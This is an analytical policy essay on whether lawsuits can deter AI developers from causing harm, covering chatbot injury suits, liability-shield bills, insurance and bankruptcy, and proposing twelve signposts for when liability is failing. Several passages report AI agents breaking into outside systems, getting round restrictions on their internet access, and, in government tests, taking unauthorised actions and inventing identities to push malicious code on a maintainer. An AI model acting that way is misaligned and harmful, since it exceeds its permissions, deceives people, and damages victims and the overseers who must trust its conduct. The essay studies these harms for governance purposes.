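Her parents' main argument concerns the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for how its models should behave. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the Model Spec treats refusing to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm rule that users can't override, but gives less authority to its guidance against regulated medical advice. If the family is right, OpenAI was strictest where it faced well-funded plaintiffs and damages fixed by statute.

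A more innocent explanation is that copying a book is fairly easy to define, whereas a firm ban on medical advice would affect the more than 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health every week. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said its newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help. Before Wan's parents sued, a pastor had also sued OpenAI over health advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports his allegation that ChatGPT's answers led him to delay care until he had a severe pulmonary embolism.

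### The break-ins and OpenAI's pause

None of this prevented the break-ins of 2026. By the time they began, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion and OpenAI was defending the twelve combined suits. Florida sued OpenAI in June, the same month that an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal.

The formula predicts this because a developer compares the cost of each precaution with the damages it would avoid, so expensive lawsuits involving teenagers give the developer no reason to isolate its test systems. The known losses from the break-ins were small, and most victims took months to learn whose agents were responsible. Comparing the two cases is of limited use because nobody can count the break-ins that fear of a lawsuit prevented.

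OpenAI later paused training of its most capable models. When Florida asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, a spokesman replied that OpenAI had already paused and would not resume until it had more safeguards (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). A Press Trust of India report from that month, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, attributes the pause to an agent that got round restrictions on its internet access on 20 September. OpenAI did not give liability as a reason for the pause.

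AI companies have some reason not to say publicly that a lawsuit prompted a safety change, since that could help the plaintiff. In most American courts, a plaintiff can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was careless, because lawmakers didn't want to discourage repairs. But California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that this protection does not cover strict liability for defective products, which is one of the claims in the ChatGPT cases.

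The size of the pause is better evidence of OpenAI's motives than the explanation is. Stopping work on its best models almost certainly cost the company far more than any damages from the known break-ins could have. Fear of paying for those incidents therefore can't explain the pause, but fear of a much larger accident might, as might concern about regulators, customers or the danger itself.

### Lawyers and contract terms

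In court, OpenAI has disputed nearly every part of the claims against it. In the lawsuit over Adam Raine's suicide, it says that ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that OpenAI also argued that he misused the product and that its liability is limited. In the Florida State University shooting case, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

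Some of OpenAI's defences would help it in every case. In the combined suits, it calls ChatGPT a "software based service", not a product, according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the court agrees, the product liability claims could fail regardless of the evidence about the chatbot's design.

OpenAI also tried to reduce the number of cases. After a man killed his mother and then himself, allegedly because ChatGPT had fed his delusions, his estate sued OpenAI in federal court and hers sued in state court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss his estate's suit because it overlapped with hers. The judge refused in April 2026, partly because encouraging self-harm and encouraging violence against others raise different questions, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026).

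Any defendant would do most of this, so a vigorous defence does not show that a company has neglected safety. According to a National Law Review article, safety work now also helps with legal defence, because a developer with well-documented tests will be in a better position in court. The article also predicts that plaintiffs will demand internal safety evaluations to prove what OpenAI knew, which supports Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from looking for problems.

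Settlements also limit what other developers can learn about the damages they might face. Character Technologies and Google reached five settlements in January 2026, but *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the terms were not immediately available.

### Shields and safe harbours

The most direct attempt to limit liability for disasters was an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, calls an OpenAI initiative. It would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms". The bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defines these as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological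 or nuclear weapon, or from an AI system that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

A developer would have qualified for protection from liability if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and had published a safety protocol, followed it, and reported its test results. Carelessness alone would no longer have made it liable. A careless developer that met these conditions could owe the full amount if its agents did $900 million of damage, but would owe nothing if they did $1.1 billion. In the example of the $300 million precaution, where the loss is $100 billion, the expected share paid would fall to about zero even for a developer that could pay in full.

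The conditions could have preserved some incentive to take precautions, since a developer whose protocol included the $300 million precaution would have lost its protection by skipping it. But developers would have written their own protocols, and the bill listed topics to cover without setting a standard to meet, so the legally safest protocol would have promised little.

OpenAI said the bill would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible" and that Anthropic said the bill offered "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The bill's sponsor conceded in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief (PPC Land, 2026). The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May (Illinois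 General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026), and the legislature passed a different one.

OpenAI also endorsed Illinois's new law, SB 315, which requires yearly outside audits of the largest developers from 2028 and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) mentions no liability shield in the law, but says that only the state attorney general, not victims, can enforce its safety rules.

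Other lobbying has aimed at state regulation. According to *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by the pseudonymous critic nomadsvagabonds, OpenAI asked California's governor in August 2025 to treat developers that follow federal or international frameworks as complying with the state's rules. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). These measures would still let victims claim damages, but losing state incident reports might make it harder for them to trace a harm. Senator Lummis's federal bill, which covers professionals' use of AI, would restrict damages directly.

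Developers have also lobbied for stricter rules. Anthropic supported an Illinois bill that would have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. In a letter of 28 August, OpenAI (2026) urged California's governor to sign a bill on the safety of children who use companion chatbots. A company that has already added protections under pressure from lawsuits benefits if its rivals have to add them too.

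### Suits that ask a judge to stop development

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026, and with Florida's case, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe the main allegation as a consumer-protection claim that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. The complaints also cite OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face, and Iowa's has a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. The states are therefore asking courts to punish careless testing even though Hugging Face has not sued.

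Besides penalties, the states want an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. On 12 November, a group of nonprofits including Public Citizen sued in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models.

The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices, which lets private plaintiffs win a court order or get their money back, but not win damages. They must show that they lost money or property themselves. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement by showing that it diverted staff time to counter an unlawful practice, which may help the nonprofits.

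A court order to stop development would work even against a company that couldn't pay for a disaster, and nobody would have to trace a harm first. But the judge would have to decide how dangerous future models are and when development could resume, without a statute to guide the decision. The complaint also quotes warnings by two of the companies' own leaders, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, that AI could destroy civilisation. If the lawsuit succeeds, executives at other companies may decide not to voice such fears publicly.

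### Judgments that arrive after the model has gone

Garcia's case settled 23 months after her son's death, before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. The Raines' case was still pending 18 months after Adam's death. Anthropic settled more than four years after it began downloading pirated books. A trial and appeals would take additional time. In a similar case over social media, a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a child. The trial judge upheld the verdict in June 2026, but Meta said it expected to win on appeal.

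Developers replace models faster than courts decide cases. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-4o 14 months later and GPT-5 15 months after that. Adam Raine died 11 months after GPT-4o came out, and OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT less than a year after the lawsuit over his death began. A court order to fix GPT-4o's design would therefore achieve nothing, but rulings on general questions, such as whether a chatbot is a product, would still apply to its successors.

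Delay also makes damages cheaper for the developer. If its managers discount future money at a rate r each year, damages paid t years after the harm are worth

damages / (1 + r)^t

at the time of the harm. Suppose a developer is certain to lose in court and can pay in full, so that the $300 million precaution saves it $500 million a year in expected damages. If it pays four years after the harm and r is 20%, which is plausible for a fast-growing start-up, the saving is worth only $241 million, and the developer skips the precaution. At 10% the saving is worth $342 million, and the developer takes it. Interest added by the court would offset some of this.

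At 20%, the precaution stops being worthwhile once payment takes longer than about 2.8 years. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy 2.6 years after Garcia's son died, though her family had already settled.

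## Signposts that liability cannot deter

A government that relies on liability to make AI developers careful needs to find out if the approach is failing before a disaster proves it. RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, developed a method for this kind of problem, called assumption-based planning, while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extrapolating trends, which works badly when the future is very uncertain. With RAND's method, planners instead start from an existing plan and look for the assumptions that could fail.

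### The five steps

James Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) explains the steps with a plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio. The same steps suit a plan to govern AI through liability.

| Step | Dinner on the patio | Governing AI through liability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the assumptions | The guest is free on Friday, the weather is good, the car starts | Victims can trace harm, courts work reasonably fast, developers can pay |
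| 2. Pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable | The guest's availability, if it is a first date | Tracing and payment |
| 3. Choose signposts | A forecast of rain that morning | A fall in developers' payable assets compared with the losses they could cause |
| 4. Take shaping actions, which help keep an assumption true | Repair the unreliable car | Require developers to keep logs |
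| 5. Prepare hedging actions, in case an assumption fails anyway | Arrange to borrow a neighbour's car | Prepare a public fund for victims, or safety rules that don't depend on lawsuits |

An assumption can be essential but unlikely to fail. Every claim for damages, for example, depends on the developer's ability to pay, but that ability is in doubt only when the loss is large compared with the developer's assets.

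Dewar puts particular value on finding assumptions that nobody has written down, and the liability plan has at least one. Five of the break-ins of 2026 have a named developer, and in three of those the developer identified itself. Anyone who takes these cases as proof that harm can be traced is assuming that developers will keep coming forward, and they may not if each admission could cost them billions.

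Dewar calls insurance a classic hedging action because it pays out when a plan goes wrong. Here, insurance that developers buy is closer to a shaping action, since it helps keep the assumption that they can pay damages true, and a public fund would be the hedge.

Dewar concedes that it is hard to count the surprises the method has prevented. The method also gives planners no formula for how likely an assumption is to fail, so they have to rely on judgement.

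### What makes a signpost usable

In the RAND report *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) require a signpost to be unambiguous and genuine. To be useful, it also has to be observable, hard to fake and early enough to act on. Planners need to set the threshold in advance, because after an incident everyone with a stake in the plan has a reason to argue that the incident doesn't count.

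Clear signposts are hard to find. The Army, for example, assumed it would keep its main role in maintaining stability around the world. The planners decided that even if the United Nations stepped into seven conflicts in a row instead of the United States, the evidence would be ambiguous. They recommended treating each case as corroborating evidence and weighing it against cases that pointed the other way. A single settlement or dismissed lawsuit should likewise be weighed against contrary cases.

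Shell's planning for a North Atlantic gas field is a good example of an early signpost. The oil company was considering an expensive platform there that made sense only if gas prices stayed high. European countries had informally agreed to limit the Soviet Union to 35% of their oil and gas markets, and Shell feared that better relations would end the limit and bring in cheap Soviet gas. Its planners therefore watched Soviet politics and identified Mikhail Gorbachev as one of the people who might lead reform. If they had watched only gas prices, the warning might have come after Shell had built the platform.

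Court judgments can arrive years after the harm, so changes in developers' finances, insurance terms and record-keeping are earlier signposts of whether liability can deter them.

How early a warning must come depends on how long the response takes. Dewar and colleagues suggest estimating how soon the assumption could fail, how well planners could foresee the failure, and how long an action would take to work. Suppose a signpost would give six months' warning of a disaster, but passing and implementing a law to create a compensation fund would take two years. Lawmakers would have to start 18 months before the signpost appeared, so in practice they should start now.

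Developers could game some measures. A company could borrow cash shortly before it publishes its accounts, or promptly report many trivial incidents to make a larger share of incidents appear traced. It could also lobby for a narrow definition of an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds that definitions already differ. The public AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has happened. California's definition includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt.

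The signposts below therefore use a fixed definition of a serious incident, which is one in which an AI system contributes to a death, causes at least $1 million of loss, or enters an outside organisation's computers without permission. Repeated effects of one failure count once, so the 2,000 packages uploaded to RubyGems are one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures as an unsolved problem, and other rules would be reasonable, but readings taken before and after a change of rule could not be compared.

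Dewar and colleagues also advise planners to decide who will monitor each signpost, which may be someone outside their organisation. Insurance regulators are well placed to collect data on policy limits, and bankruptcy courts publish what creditors receive. Someone other than the developers should measure how often outsiders trace their models.

### Where the thresholds come from

A developer whose expected share paid is 0.6 has reason to buy any precaution that costs up to 60 cents per dollar of harm it prevents. The threshold for a signpost therefore depends on the cost of the precaution the planner wants liability to induce. The table varies the cost of a precaution that halves a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion loss, which prevents $500 million of expected harm a year.

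| Yearly cost of the precaution | Expected share needed | Payable assets needed, if liability is certain | Chance of liability and fraction paid needed, if the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0.01 | $1 billion | 0.10 each |
| $50 million | 0.1 | $10 billion | 0.32 each |
| $150 million | 0.3 | $30 billion | 0.55 each |
| $300 million | 0.6 | $60 billion | 0.77 each |
| $450 million | 0.9 | $90 billion | 0.95 each |

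If a government relies on liability only for cheap precautions, such as cutting test systems off from the internet, and leaves expensive ones to regulators, it could use a threshold of 0.1. If it has no other policy, it needs a threshold nearer 0.9, because liability would have to induce almost every precaution worth taking.

The signposts below use a threshold of 0.6. This is lenient, because it marks the point at which liability would fail to induce the $300 million precaution even if everything else worked perfectly. If outsiders traced exactly 60% of harms and the developer could pay exactly 60% of the loss, its expected share would be at most 0.36, and less if some victims did not sue or lost in court. If victims sued 80% of the time and won 80% of those cases, someone would have to trace 94% of harms before even a developer able to pay in full had an expected share of 0.6. A reading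 past the threshold is therefore strong evidence that liability fails to deter, but a reading short of it is only weak evidence that liability works.

### Twelve signposts

| Assumption | Measure | Threshold for failure | Reading in early December 2026 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing | Share of serious incidents that outsiders trace without the developer's help | Below 60% | Crossed: at most two of the five break-ins | Require incident reports. Prepare fees or inspections, which need no tracing |
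| Tracing | Median days until someone names the developer | Above 30 | Crossed: above 80 | Make developers keep logs for longer |
| Tracing | Share of serious incidents involving open-weight or unidentified models | Above 40% | Unknown: nobody has a full count | Require tests before publication. Prepare a fund for victims |
| Proof | Appeal rulings on developers' duties | A state's highest court or a federal appeals court finds no duty to people whom users harm | Not crossed: no such ruling is known | Write the duty into a statute |
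| Payment | Payable assets divided by a modelled severe loss | Below 0.6 | At $100 billion, crossed for small laboratories. At $1 trillion, crossed for nearly all | Prepare a backstop with fees based on risk |
| Payment | Debts that rank ahead of victims or level with them | Victims would recover less than 60% in bankruptcy | Probably crossed for Anthropic at $100 billion, if it went bankrupt | Rank victims ahead of lenders and suppliers |
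| Payment | Share of serious incidents from developers with under $600 million | Above 40% | Not crossed: none of the five break-ins | Require insurance before release |
| Payment | Share of victims' claims that bankrupt developers pay | Below 60% | Probably crossed by Character Technologies, but the case is unfinished | Make developers set money aside |
| Insurance | Largest AI cover that one developer can buy | Below $600 million | Crossed: the largest reported is about $300 million | Prepare an industry pool or a public layer |
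| Insurance | Share of deployers' liability policies that exclude AI | Above 40% | Unknown: regulators count filings, not policies | Require deployers to carry cover |
| Insurance | Premium saving from a precaution | Less than the precaution costs | Probably crossed: no large discount is known | Send inspectors to require the precaution |
| Law | Caps on damages, or shields from liability | A cap below 60% of the modelled loss, or a shield for careless developers | Not crossed: no such law is known for frontier developers | Charge a fee for the excused risk. Set safety rules directly |

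Several thresholds follow from the 0.6. If more than 40% of serious incidents involved models that nobody could identify, or that left no record with a developer, it would be very hard to hold developers liable for 60% of them. The $600 million figure is 60% of a $1 billion loss, so an uninsured developer with less than $600 million would fail the test even for a modest disaster.

The threshold is 30 days because OpenAI's default in 2025 was to keep customers' logs for up to 30 days, and investigators who take longer may find the evidence gone. If developers start keeping logs for six months, planners could raise the threshold to about 180 days.

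*Appeal rulings.* In the Florida State University shooting cases, OpenAI argued in October that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If an appeals court accepted the argument about criminal use, the developer's chance of being held liable for a user's crime could fall close to zero in that state. If it accepted only the argument about products, victims could still sue for negligence.

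The plaintiffs amended their claims, and on 25 November OpenAI was again asking the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). An appeal is probably still far off. Even on appeal, a federal court's reading of Florida law would not bind Florida's courts, so planners should count it as corroborating evidence until the state's Supreme Court rules. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Eastland that it is legally unsettled whether developers must make their models safe against harmful use and how far users are responsible for their own instructions.

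*Competing debts.* Under the formula for a bankrupt developer, victims recover at least 60% of their loss, L, only if the claims of equally ranked creditors, C, are no more than A / 0.6 − L, where A is the developer's assets. With the $131.7 billion that Anthropic held in June 2026 and a $100 billion loss, the limit is about $120 billion. Anthropic has reportedly committed to spend about $450 billion on computing, so its suppliers would have to resell nearly three-quarters of that capacity to bring their claims below the limit. Debts secured on the developer's property reduce victims' recovery more. Even with no supplier claims, secured loans of more than about $72 billion would push that recovery below 60%.

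*Claims in bankruptcy.* A company that sells everything and closes usually gets no formal discharge of its debts under American law, but victims have nobody left to collect from, so the useful measure is how much they actually receive. The terms of the sale also matter because they determine whether a buyer can keep using the technology without taking on the claims. National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11* explains that a court order freeing a buyer from the seller's old claims doesn't protect it from liability for its own later conduct.

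In November the judge let Character Technologies go ahead with its sale process but did not approve the releases from liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. The court may consider the releases separately. If it approves them, other buyers of failing AI companies will probably ask for the same protection.

*Insurance terms.* Verisk is considering more optional exclusions, including one for AI agents, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article in the Hindustan Times. The article also describes a suggestion by David Sacks that would tie insurance more closely to safety. If staff reported a safety problem internally under the White House's voluntary accord, an insurer could in some circumstances use their report to deny cover to the company's directors. Directors would then have a personal reason to fix problems,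 but also a reason to discourage staff from reporting them.

*Caps and shields.* Planners will need to read each bill's clause on state law. Lau and colleagues cite a *Politico* report that Representative Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only less strict state AI laws and expands safety incident reporting. That version would not obviously cross the threshold, and the incident reports could improve the tracing measures. A version that overrode stricter state laws might cross the threshold if courts read it as blocking damages claims.

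### Readings for three sizes of harm

Some of the readings depend on the size of the loss. The table gives the probability of liability at which the developer's expected share of the loss reaches 0.6, with the probability for a share of 0.1 in brackets. "Impossible" means that the developer could not pay enough to reach that share even if it were certain to be held liable.

| Developer | $1 billion harm | $100 billion harm | $1 trillion harm |
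|---|---|---|---|
| Small laboratory with $1 billion | 0.6 (0.1) | Impossible (impossible) | Impossible (impossible) |
| Anthropic, with all $131.7 billion available to victims | 0.6 (0.1) | 0.6 (0.1) | Impossible (0.76) |
| Anthropic, bankrupt and sharing with suppliers owed $450 billion | Would not arise | Impossible (0.42) | Impossible (impossible) |
| Alphabet, with $325 billion | 0.6 (0.1) | 0.6 (0.1) | Impossible (0.31) |
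| A company whose other businesses would still be worth $1.5 trillion | 0.6 (0.1) | 0.6 (0.1) | 0.6 (0.1) |

The large developers can pay for a $1 billion harm, so whether liability deters them depends on the tracing and proof measures. With the 0.41 chance of liability from the earlier four-step example, a developer would buy precautions costing up to 41 cents for each dollar of harm prevented. The chance is probably higher in chatbot and copyright cases, because the plaintiffs know whose product they are complaining about, and probably lower in fraud and hacking cases.

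A $100 billion harm is the hardest to judge. Governments would investigate it with subpoenas and large budgets, so they would be more likely than a fraud victim to find the developer. Whether a developer like Anthropic could pay depends on whether its customers stayed, which nobody can observe beforehand. Small laboratories clearly could not pay, so liability gives them almost no reason to prevent a loss of this size, however good the tracing.

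For a trillion-dollar harm, no improvement in tracing or proof could raise Anthropic's or Alphabet's share to 0.6. Liability might still induce fairly cheap precautions. If the $300 million measure halved a 1% yearly chance of a trillion-dollar loss, it would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year, so a developer would need a share of only 0.06 to buy it. With all its money at stake, Anthropic would buy it if the chance of liability were at least 0.46. But the payment assumption has already failed for costlier precautions against the largest harms, so a government should be preparing its hedging actions.

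### False signals

Anthropic's switch to buying books and OpenAI's parental controls are reasonable evidence that liability can work in the first column of the table, where large developers can pay. They are very weak evidence about the other two columns, where the same companies might not be able to pay. Planners can keep these cases separate by recording the size of the harm next to each signpost reading.

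A drop in known cases can also be misleading. Suppose AI systems cause 40 serious incidents in one year and outsiders trace 20 of them. The next year, the systems cause 80 and outsiders trace 10. Known cases have halved, but incidents have doubled and the share traced has fallen from 50% to 12.5%.

Public databases can't correct for this, because they depend on what people notice and report. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that 123 named contributors had sent 84% of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions, so the count could drop because a few volunteers lost interest. The paper treats such databases as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, which can show that a problem exists but not that it has gone away.

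*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to investors. It notes that the incident databases miss incidents the media didn't cover and overrepresent large English-speaking companies. When a company's disclosures missed an incident, the comparison doesn't show whether the incident cost the company nothing or the company kept the cost quiet. The sample leaves out OpenAI, which is privately owned, although the databases link it to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

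An increase in reported incidents can be a good sign. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company that made reporting easier would probably learn of more incidents without having caused more.

A government could get round these problems by staging harmless intrusions. It could use several developers' models against organisations that had agreed to take part, and see how many of the intrusions outside investigators could trace. Because the government would know the true total, developers couldn't improve the result by staying quiet. If investigators traced 20 out of 50, the estimate would be 40%, give or take about 14 percentage points. The investigators couldn't be told exactly when the intrusions were coming, or they would look harder than a real victim does.

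Tests with a known number of runs already address a related question, how often agents misbehave. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes tests in July 2026 in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access. Agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Some invented identities to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The models' developers were known, but a victim would still have had to argue over whether the institute or the developer was at fault, so tracing an incident to a developer's model does not mean a court would hold that developer liable.

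Planners also need to distinguish developers that liability has not yet deterred from those it can't deter. The break-ins of 2026 happened at companies that could easily have paid for the damage. Nobody is known to have won damages for them, and lawyers still disagree about what the companies owed the victims. Clearer law and faster tracing might change how those companies run their tests. These changes would do little to deter a small laboratory that could cause a $100 billion disaster, because its expected share would be 0.01 even if every victim won.

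Recalculating the share as if liability were certain is a simple way to tell the two apart. If the share rises above the threshold, better courts, logs and reports could still fix the plan. If it doesn't, only more money from elsewhere, or a policy that doesn't depend on damages, would help.

Saying that liability has not deterred developers yet can become an excuse, so planners need a deadline for judging it. A planner could wait for the first large damages award over an AI agent's conduct and then allow one generation of models, about 15 months at OpenAI's recent pace. If other developers were still making the same mistake with their new models, the planner would treat the tracing and proof assumptions as false. Weil argues that the expectation of liability is enough to deter, which implies a shorter wait because developers should respond before the first award.

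### Signs that the assumptions are holding

Tracing would look more reliable if investigators named the right developer in more than 77% of staged intrusions, which would leave room for an equal shortfall in payment. Success with open-weight models and agents run by customers would be an even better sign, since the known cases include neither. An appeal ruling that developers owe a duty of care to strangers harmed by users would strengthen the assumption about proof in that state.

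To judge whether damages can be paid, planners should look for money that would still be available if the developer failed. Examples would be outside insurers offering a single developer tens of billions of dollars of cover, or developers setting aside money for victims that other creditors couldn't reach. It would also be encouraging if a bankrupt developer paid its victims at least 60 cents on the dollar, though only as evidence about losses of that size.

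The clearest sign that liability can deter would be a change in a developer's conduct with no other likely cause. For example, a developer might adopt an expensive precaution soon after a court made a rival pay, before anyone had sued the developer itself and without a new law or government inquiry. This has not clearly happened with chatbots, since OpenAI introduced parental controls only after the Raines had sued it. A developer might also buy a precaution after its insurer offered a discount for it. Planners could compare the dates of the offer and the purchase to check which came first.

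The sale of Character Technologies is a modest sign of this kind. Its investment banker approached 28 possible buyers before the bankruptcy, according to National Law Review. The prospective buyers found the product and its users attractive, but saw the lawsuits and regulators' actions as significant obstacles to a deal. Legal claims therefore seem to have lowered the price the company could get, which gives the owners of other start-ups a reason to avoid such claims. But this deterrent works only while a company has value left to lose, and buyers will worry less about old lawsuits if courts routinely free them from the seller's liabilities.

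Dewar and colleagues' advice to weigh corroborating evidence against contrary evidence also applies to these signs. Five successful lawsuits over chatbots should not offset one small laboratory releasing a model that could cause a $100 billion loss, because the lawsuits don't change what that laboratory could pay.
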